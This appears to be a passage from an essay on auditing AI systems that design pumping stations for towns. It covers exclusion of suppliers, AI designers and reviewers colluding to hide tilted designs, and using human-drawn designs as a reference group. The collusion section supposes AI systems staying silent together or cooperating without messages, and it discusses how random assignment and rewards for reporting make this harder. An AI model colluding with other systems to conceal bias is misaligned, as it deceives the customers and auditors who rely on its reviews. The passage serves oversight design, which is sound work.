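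A varied market also doesn't guarantee that every supplier gets a chance. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3% if the firms had chosen randomly and independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap isn't necessarily all unfair exclusion. But it suggests that a valve maker that one AI designer never chooses can't count on the others to choose it.

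### Collusion

A designer and its reviewer might also cooperate against the customer. Two companies could agree to overlook each other's tilts, or the AI systems could do so for their own aims. Drexler examined collusion between AI systems in his 2019 report and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He asked what conditions would make it a losing strategy even for a superintelligent AI that cared only about itself.

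His answer is that collusion becomes harder as more systems have to take part and as their knowledge, abilities and roles differ more. Each participant must expect the others to keep to the plan, and any one of them can ruin it by reporting it. He concluded that people can easily prevent collusion among systems that answer questions.

Copies of one model might all stay silent about a hidden tilt in a design. But if ten different reviewers each had a 90% chance of staying silent and decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The towns could make it harder for reviewers to agree to stay silent by choosing them at random after the design is finished, keeping them from exchanging messages, and rewarding them for reporting problems that a separate check confirms.

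Drexler's case is much weaker when the same designer and reviewer are paired on thousands of jobs, since each has many chances to learn what the other will tolerate. Very capable systems might also predict one another well enough to cooperate without exchanging messages. Assigning reviewers at random and banning messages between the systems might not stop them, but it would at least remove the easiest ways to agree.

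Preventing AI designers from colluding does not correct a bias they happen to share. Rewarding two honest designers for exposing each other won't help if neither treats a biased choice as a problem.

### A second designer as a reference group

A second AI designer is useful to an auditor even if it wins few orders, because its plans provide a reference group. She can send it the specifications of stations the first designer has already drawn and, at little cost, compare how the two handle the same tasks. The comparison can also reveal properties that nobody has thought to count. For example, if one designer's controllers get the time from an internet server and the other's use a built-in clock, the auditor can notice the difference and then count it across the whole portfolio.

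However, like the comparison of models in VIBENCH, this can't show which designer is closer to human practice or reveal a tilt that both share, so she still needs some designs by people.

The towns could provide these by continuing to give some orders to engineering firms, but a small share would allow only a rough comparison. If the towns assigned 200 of the 2,000 stations to firms at random, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of about ten points. Even if firms designed half of the stations, she would have only about a 61% chance of detecting a five-point tilt. Paying firms to draw duplicate designs for the AI designer's sites, as in the earlier audit, would take fewer designs, and the firms would not have to win any orders to build.
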